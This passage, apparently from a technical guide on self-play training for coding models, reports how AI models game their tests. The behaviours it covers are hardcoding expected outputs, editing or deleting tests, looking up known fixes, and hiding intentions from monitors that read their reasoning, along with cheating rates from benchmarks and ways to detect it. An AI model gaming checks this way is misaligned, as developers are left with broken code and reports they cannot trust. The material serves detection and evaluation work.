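Progress can also stop if the solver's attempts become too alike. Bailey and colleagues tried training the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, and its answers quickly lost their variety. Most tasks then had a solve rate of either 0 or 1, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from. Self-play with CISPO reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. Self-play worked when they instead trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time.

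It is harder to show that a loop stopped improving because it reached the limit of the model's knowledge, though Absolute Zero's lack of improvement at large k fits that explanation. A closed loop can't discover facts that are in neither the model nor the verifier, such as the commands of a software library the model never encountered. But it can work out new consequences of the information it has, as AlphaZero did from the rules of chess. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts. The model's existing knowledge therefore doesn't set a fixed limit when a verifier can confirm new results.

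### Signs to monitor

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rates bunch at 0 and 1 | The solver's attempts are too alike, or the tasks no longer match its ability | Use a training rule that preserves variety, or adjust the proposer |
| Tasks grow longer or one form takes over | The proposer is exploiting the difficulty reward | Read a sample and add a quality judge |
| Tasks repeat the prompt or earlier tasks | The proposer is copying | Reject near-duplicates |
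| New tasks are as predictable as the last round's | The loop is running out of material | Stop or add real problems |
| Usable tasks increase but accuracy on real problems doesn't | The tasks are off target | Show the proposer real problems that the solver fails |
| pass@k falls at large k | The solver is losing alternative solutions | Return to an earlier version |

Several of these signs can appear together. To find the cause, a developer can restart training twice from the same saved solver, once with an earlier version of the proposer and once with the current proposer and a batch of new real problems. If the earlier proposer restores progress, the current one has probably degenerated. If only the new problems help, the loop had probably run out of new material.

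## Detecting code that passes the tests without solving the task

A solver can game its reward with useless programs, just as a proposer can with useless tasks. Tests check only a sample of the inputs a program should handle, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on almost every other input. This is true of both human-written tests and tests the model wrote itself.

### Three ways to pass without a solution

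Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and its three tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [2, 2, 1]. This function passes:

```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    stored = {
        (3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
        (5, 4): [4, 5],
        (2, 2, 1): [1, 2, 2],
    }
    return stored.get(tuple(numbers), numbers)
```

The code special-cases the tests, which is also called hardcoding. It looks up the answers for the three tested lists and returns any other list unchanged, so it fails on [9, 7].

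A model can also alter the tests or the environment that runs them, for example by changing an expected output or deleting a failing test. The submitted function may then show no sign of cheating.

A model trying to write a general solution can also produce a flawed program that passes the tests. For example, a sorting function with room for only 1,000 different values will pass if every number in the tests is below 1,000. Such overfitted code gets the same undeserved reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) adds a borderline category, "heuristic solutions", which includes programs that solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones.

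More varied tests expose special-casing and overfitting, but they don't help if the model can rewrite the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. If only one of the four hidden tests for the sorting function uses a list that is already in order, the function passes all the visible tests and a quarter of the hidden ones, a gap of 0.75. The gap doesn't show whether the model cheated or overfit unintentionally.

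### Measuring how often models cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks that they can't solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong expected output and one with an added test that contradicts an existing test. A program that follows the description must fail the tests, so every pass shows that the model took a shortcut. The prompt tells models not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any that are flawed.

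When one expected output was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. When the tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. On those tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

The rates come from tasks where honest work can't succeed, so they don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues object that many of these "cheats" corrected a faulty test, which a developer might welcome despite the instruction.

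EvilGenie mostly uses problems that can be solved without cheating. Three commercial coding agents had ten minutes for each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, working in a folder where they could read and edit the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten tests. The table shows the results for the 145 problems with sound tests.

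| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests or script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The agents special-cased the tests on four, three and two of these problems. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the increase is large. Faulty tests can leave cheating as the only way to earn the reward, so developers should remove them before training.

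Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models in a single setup, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no significant overall trend in cheating by release date, though Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones. Models may now cheat mainly on harder tasks than these.

### Rates reported in 2026

Published rates for newer models range from well under 1% to more than a third, largely because they count different things.

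Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes how a judge model checked training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the judge flagged 20–28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The low rate of successful cheating therefore depends on the environments as well as the model. That rate also seems to exclude special-casing, which needs no outside material.

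Anthropic had more trouble with tasks in which the model operates a computer's graphical interface. About half of these environments rewarded cheating or left an easy way to do it, partly because staff had checked them using older models, which couldn't find some of the weaknesses. Environments need to be checked again whenever a stronger model trains in them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, but it didn't publish the rate. METR also estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of the model's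 ability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, where a model has to find a hidden string rather than pass unit tests. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

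### Effects on later behaviour

Rewarding shortcuts in code can change how a model behaves elsewhere. For the 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers trained a model in coding environments they knew to be hackable, taken from the company's own training process. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), learning to hack drastically increased the model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. This spread from a narrow bad habit to unrelated bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Later training on human feedback removed the misalignment from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

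The researchers had taught the model about possible hacks through specially written documents or prompts, and had chosen environments where the hacks worked. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model hacks regularly, but not how often ordinary training leads to that.

The spread also depended on what the model was told. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, so it is following instructions when it hacks. This reduced the wider misbehaviour, but Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why and that later research found gaps in the protection. The model still learns to hack, so inoculation doesn't improve its programs.

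Other attempts to change the model's attitude beforehand have failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarding the models for hacking 103 coding problems. The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave gpt-oss-20b "character training", which teaches a model particular values, but it still learned to hack when they then trained it in hackable coding environments.

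Models can also learn to hack tests by imitating hacked solutions, which pass the tests without solving the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built tasks in which they could check both whether a program passed its tests and whether its mathematics was right. Models learned to hack the tests when hacked solutions made up as little as 1% of the examples they were trained to imitate. Reinforcement learning then made the behaviour more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. A loop that fine-tunes a model on its own passing programs should therefore screen out hacked solutions first.

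### Restoring the original tests and hiding some

The simplest defence is to copy the original tests back before scoring, as Self-play SWE-RL does. The copy has to include every file that affects the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists stored reference outputs and test data among the things agents alter. Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests and also made tests read-only. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop a model from special-casing tests it can read.

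Checking only whether the test files changed is a poor way to find incorrect programs. In EvilGenie, this check flagged six Gemini runs. The agent had deleted the test script in five of them and edited it in the other, but all six programs were correct.

Hiding every test cut cheating on ImpossibleBench almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell because the agents couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Hiding only some of the tests is a compromise. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to what a judge model found. Their results contain 14 cases of reward hacking across all 154 problems, and the hidden tests exposed seven. Another three had already failed the visible tests. The remaining four passed both sets, including the correct program from the run in which Gemini edited the script. Agents also often combined a few stored answers with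 a mostly general program, which could handle many of the hidden inputs.

Hidden tests look more useful for training than for research on cheating, because a hack that fails the visible tests normally earns no reward anyway. The hidden tests caught seven of the 11 hacks that passed the visible tests. They also rejected four honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Those programs didn't deserve the reward either, but it would be wrong to count them as cheating.

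The number and choice of hidden tests matter. If a program fails on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that m independent hidden tests expose it is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

The sorting function above fails on nearly every list, so one or two tests are enough to catch it. Ten tests have a 40% chance of catching a program that fails on 5% of inputs, and 59 tests have a 95% chance. Tests from the same source can also miss the same errors. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests because the test inputs were too similar.

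*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, suggests changing a suspicious input slightly as a more targeted check. If a program sorts [3, 1, 2] but not [4, 1, 2], it has probably stored the answer to the first input.

Hidden tests must also be kept from the model. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol use intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite, so a revision loop should run hidden tests only after the last revision.

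### Removing known solutions

Self-play SWE-RL also deletes the project's version history, which could reveal the answer. Gabor and colleagues cite a report that agents on SWE-bench found answers in later changes to the project, but their own experiments don't measure how much deleting the history reduces cheating.

Even after the history is deleted, an agent with web access can look up the answer online. Rogero reports that Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A model used for the audit judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution for 63% of the successful fixes. Blocking individual commands is also weak protection. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Cutting off network access is safer, although a model may still remember a public fix from its original training.

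*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants the solution or the hidden tests in the environment as bait, with a marker that proves the agent opened them. This gives clear evidence of cheating without a judge, but it misses every other kind of shortcut, so the measured rate of cheating is a minimum.

### Forbidding or permitting shortcuts

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model and task. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them not to modify the tests. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed tests instead of fitting the code to them, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

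More recent models still respond unevenly to instructions not to hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on impossible coding problems, such an instruction lowered that model's hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%. A vague instruction may not help at all. In 2025 tests by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts under the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

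Letting the model end a task by reporting that it needs human attention can work better. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This matters for revision loops, which usually send the model back to work after every failure. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

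If developers forbid a shortcut during training but still reward it, the model is likely to learn to ignore the ban. Inoculation prompting avoids this conflict by permitting the shortcut during training. It makes sense when developers can't find or fix the weaknesses that allow shortcuts, provided they restore the ban when the model is in use.

### Having another model review the code

A judge model can detect a shortcut even when the program passes every test. On EvilGenie's sound problems, GPT-5 caught all the known hacks and heuristic solutions it was asked to judge, with one false alarm. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. But people mainly reviewed programs that a judge or another check had flagged, so a hack that none of these checks flagged would be missing from the count.

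Judges catch less of the cheating in large codebases. In ImpossibleBench, Claude judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but on SWE-bench Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted the task and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare several conversations. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding conversations, of which 249 are clean and the rest cover 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The judges saw either one conversation or a group of up to ten.

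The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. The second figure is an F1 score, which counts false alarms as well as misses, although Deshpande and colleagues describe it as the share of hacks detected. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single conversations but missed most hacks, and it gained 34 points when it saw conversations in groups of ten. Judges recognised altered tests much more reliably than hacks that could be detected only by understanding the purpose of the work. They often accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it or because the agent had been open about it.

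Comparing attempts suits group relative policy optimization, which already samples several attempts at each task. However, comparison worked less well when hacks made up a larger share of the group, so it may become less effective as training makes a hack more common. The hacks in TRACE were also written specifically for it, so hacks that emerge in training may look different.

Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Across all of EvilGenie's problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of other programs. If one in a hundred passing programs were a hack, fewer than half of those it flagged would be hacks. Leaving flagged programs out of training is therefore safer than penalising them.

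Penalties can also teach models to hide their intentions. In research Rogero cites, models penalised by a monitor that read their reasoning did this and kept hacking. A developer who uses a judge in the reward should keep a second judge, and a sample for people to read, out of training to check whether the cheating has stopped or only become harder to see.

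## Measuring whether the loop has improved the model

Even a model that never games its tests can appear to improve when it hasn't. The judge may make the same mistakes as the model, or the model may have seen the test problems in its training data.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A model that overlooks the word "distinct" when it writes a function to find the second-largest distinct value may well overlook it again when it grades the function. Relying on that grade is circular evaluation, which means measuring improvement with a judge or test that makes the same errors as the system being judged.

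Models also tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. When two models judge the same pairs, each containing one summary from each model, their average preferences for their own summaries add up to 1 if they agree about quality. In the experiment, these preferences added up to more than 1, which shows the bias even without human ratings.

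Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also made it favour them more. This suggests that recognition causes some of the bias, though Panickssery and colleagues note that a correlation doesn't prove it. The bias probably doesn't require recognition, since the models Tao and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even when the prompt attributed those answers to someone else.

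The order of the summaries also affected the models' choices. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. A developer who uses a model as a judge should have it compare every pair in both orders.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's scores can drift away from human scores during a self-critique loop. For five rounds, the same model scored each of 23 college application essays from 1 to 10, suggested changes and rewrote the essay. Three people scored each version using the same rubric. GPT-3.5's scores for its revised essays rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

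Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Judging in a fresh conversation therefore removes much of the score inflation, but not the mistakes that the writer and the judge share.

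Using a different model as the judge is safer but doesn't prove that the trained model has improved. Two outside models preferred the research produced by the model trained with MASS, but that model's scores on two coding benchmarks did not rise.

The training reward is also a poor final measure, because training reinforces anything that raises it. In *Survive or Collapse*, some solvers' agreement reward approached 1 while their accuracy approached 0. A developer needs at least one measure that isn't used anywhere in the loop, including to choose which saved version to keep.

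### Benchmarks that the model has already seen

When a benchmark leaks into a model's pretraining data, the model may answer correctly from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
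|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Some endings are easy to guess, so the test needs a set of new problems for comparison. Given 80% of the text, the Qwen model completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although both models predate that contest.

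Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Engineers also reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had requested.

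The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, all of which o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

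Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The upgrade, together with new environments and token limits, raised scores significantly. A developer should therefore run the old and new versions of a model in the same scaffold instead of copying the old score from a paper.

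A leak can distort a comparison of the same model before and after training, even though both versions saw the leaked problems, because training can make a model more likely to use what it has memorised.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them useless. The table shows how much the model's accuracy on MATH-500 changed from its starting value of 49.4%.

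| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when rewards were assigned by coin toss. Even for the Qwen model, the gains from useless rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Useless rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

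Many self-play papers use Qwen models, so the gains they report may have little to do with the self-made tasks or their rewards. Absolute Zero, for example, improved Qwen models much more than Llama models. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL, which trains on majority votes, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but rarely on the others.

Their explanation is that training brings out a habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a maths problem by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. According to a later version of the paper, this happens because GRPO's clipping rule can strengthen behaviour that was already common, even when the rewards contain no information.

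Using code more often can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising code use from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to leaked problems. They trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards produced no reliable improvement. This fits their explanation, but the model may also have had no dormant habit that would help with arithmetic. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model that almost never wrote code also gained from useless rewards on two kinds of reasoning task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, and concludes that the question is still open.

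A weak baseline can also make it look as if the loop improved the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Developers should therefore test the untrained model with the best prompt they can find for it.

Misleading feedback is also a useful control for self-critique. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a revision loop that gives the model feedback based on its majority answer. When the feedback instead conflicted with the correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B still did better than without the loop, but worse than with the majority-based feedback. The paper attributes this gain to hard questions that the model kept getting wrong, where the misleading feedback marked its answers wrong and led it to reconsider. A gain from the loop therefore doesn't prove that its feedback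 is reliable.

### New ability or greater consistency

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%, because the model now usually fails to solve B even in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when both had one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models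 solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach but doesn't add new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model can.

Absolute Zero also shows gains at small k that disappear at large k. A user who takes the first answer benefits from a higher pass@1, but a system that generates a hundred programs and tests them all may do better with the model from before the loop.

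One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a maths answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024. But the judge and both models it judged were based on Qwen, so the evaluation may be partly circular, although Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to the hardest maths problems in one set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the untrained model solved. Lucky guesses are an even weaker explanation in programming, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

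A better objection is that the total can fall even when the model solves some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Some of the new successes may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

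They also trained the model using only the problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, making those failed attempts less likely. This raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks, which is stronger evidence that the usual decline is avoidable. Much of the decline came from training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

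The clearest case of new ability in code comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used families of artificial programming problems that the starting model never solved. After a long period of training with almost no reward, accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the starting model would eventually overtake the trained one, since Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

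Differences in the starting model probably explain some of the disagreement. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could master every step of a task and still fail to learn the whole task, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. Reinforcement learning produced large gains after a modest number of worked examples.

Token limits complicate these comparisons. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained reasoning models with their starting models on maths and physics. When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how often the models finished their answers within the limit. On the problems where training helped most at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

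When the starting models had enough tokens, the trained models still gave right answers more often, but they rarely solved anything new. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the net gain. Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem was beyond the starting model, so new ability may have contributed even less. Yang recommends comparing the two models at a token limit no lower than the one used in training.

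Most of the evidence supports assuming by default that a gain in pass@1 means the model more reliably solves problems it could already solve. A team that claims new ability should show that the trained model solves problems the starting model fails in hundreds of attempts, even with enough tokens for each attempt.

### Gains too small to trust

A difference between two scores may be due to chance. If both models attempt the same n problems once each, let g be the number that only the new model solves and l the number that only the old one solves. The gain is (g − l)/n, and its paired standard error is

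$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

Problems that both models solve or both fail add nothing to g or l, so the paired error is smaller than one calculated from the two scores separately.

Self-play SWE-RL gained 10.4 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. If the new model solved 75 problems that the old one failed, and failed 23 that the old one solved, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The gain would then be about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. If the counts were instead 54 and 44, the gain and the standard error would both be about 2 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain would be no evidence of improvement.

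Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. In this example, reducing it from 2 points to 1 would take about 2,000.

Small test sets are especially misleading. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, and treats this as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the decline was a single problem.

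The formula doesn't cover differences between training runs. In *CompassPlay*, the scores of three Absolute Zero runs with the same settings differed by about a point. Choosing the saved version with the highest score also inflates the result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. A developer can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

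### Testing one claim

Suppose a team reports that self-play followed by one round of self-critique raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42% to 54% on an old public set of coding problems. The model graded its own programs. The results below are invented to show how each check could change the claim.

The team starts with 1,000 problems published after the model's pretraining data ends. It checks the programs with human-written tests, and neither the tests nor the problems were used in the loop. Every version of the model gets the same scaffold, the same tool access and a token limit high enough for it to finish.

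| Version | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 300 |
| Trained with random rewards | 340 |
| Trained with self-play | 370 |
| Trained with self-play, one revision | 380 |
| Trained with self-play, two drafts, model picks one | 385 |

The announced gain of 12 points has shrunk to 8, and training accounts for only 7 of those. After self-play, the model solved 130 problems that the untrained model had failed, but failed 60 that the untrained model had solved. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the 7-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

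Revision fixed 40 wrong programs and broke 30 correct ones, a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 0.8, which could easily be chance. Writing a second draft and having the model choose between the two uses about the same number of tokens and does at least as well, so there is no reason to keep the revision step. To claim that self-play beats ordinary reinforcement learning, the team also has to train both for the same number of GPU-hours.

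For the random-reward control, the team trains a fresh copy of the model on the tasks saved from the self-play run but assigns rewards at random, with successes as frequent as in the original run. This copy gains 4 points, so only 3 of the 7 points depend on correct rewards. A 3-point difference is only about two standard errors here, so the team repeats both runs and also trains a Llama model and an OLMo model. Each of these gains 2 to 3 points from correct rewards and nothing from random ones, which makes it more likely that the 3-point difference is real.

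To test whether self-play training lets the model solve new problems, the team gives the untrained and trained models 100 attempts at each of 200 randomly chosen problems. The untrained model solves 124 of them at least once and the trained model solves 122. Training has made the model more consistent, but there is no sign that it can solve more problems.

The team also scores each type of task separately, because an average can hide a loss.

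| Type of task | Problems | Solved before | Solved after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 400 | 160 | 216 |
| Graph and grid algorithms | 300 | 75 | 105 |
| Repairing existing code | 300 | 65 | 49 |

After self-play, the model was better at writing new code but worse at repairing old code, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Self-play raised pass@1 on new problems from 30% to 37%, and about 3 of those 7 percentage points depended on correct rewards.
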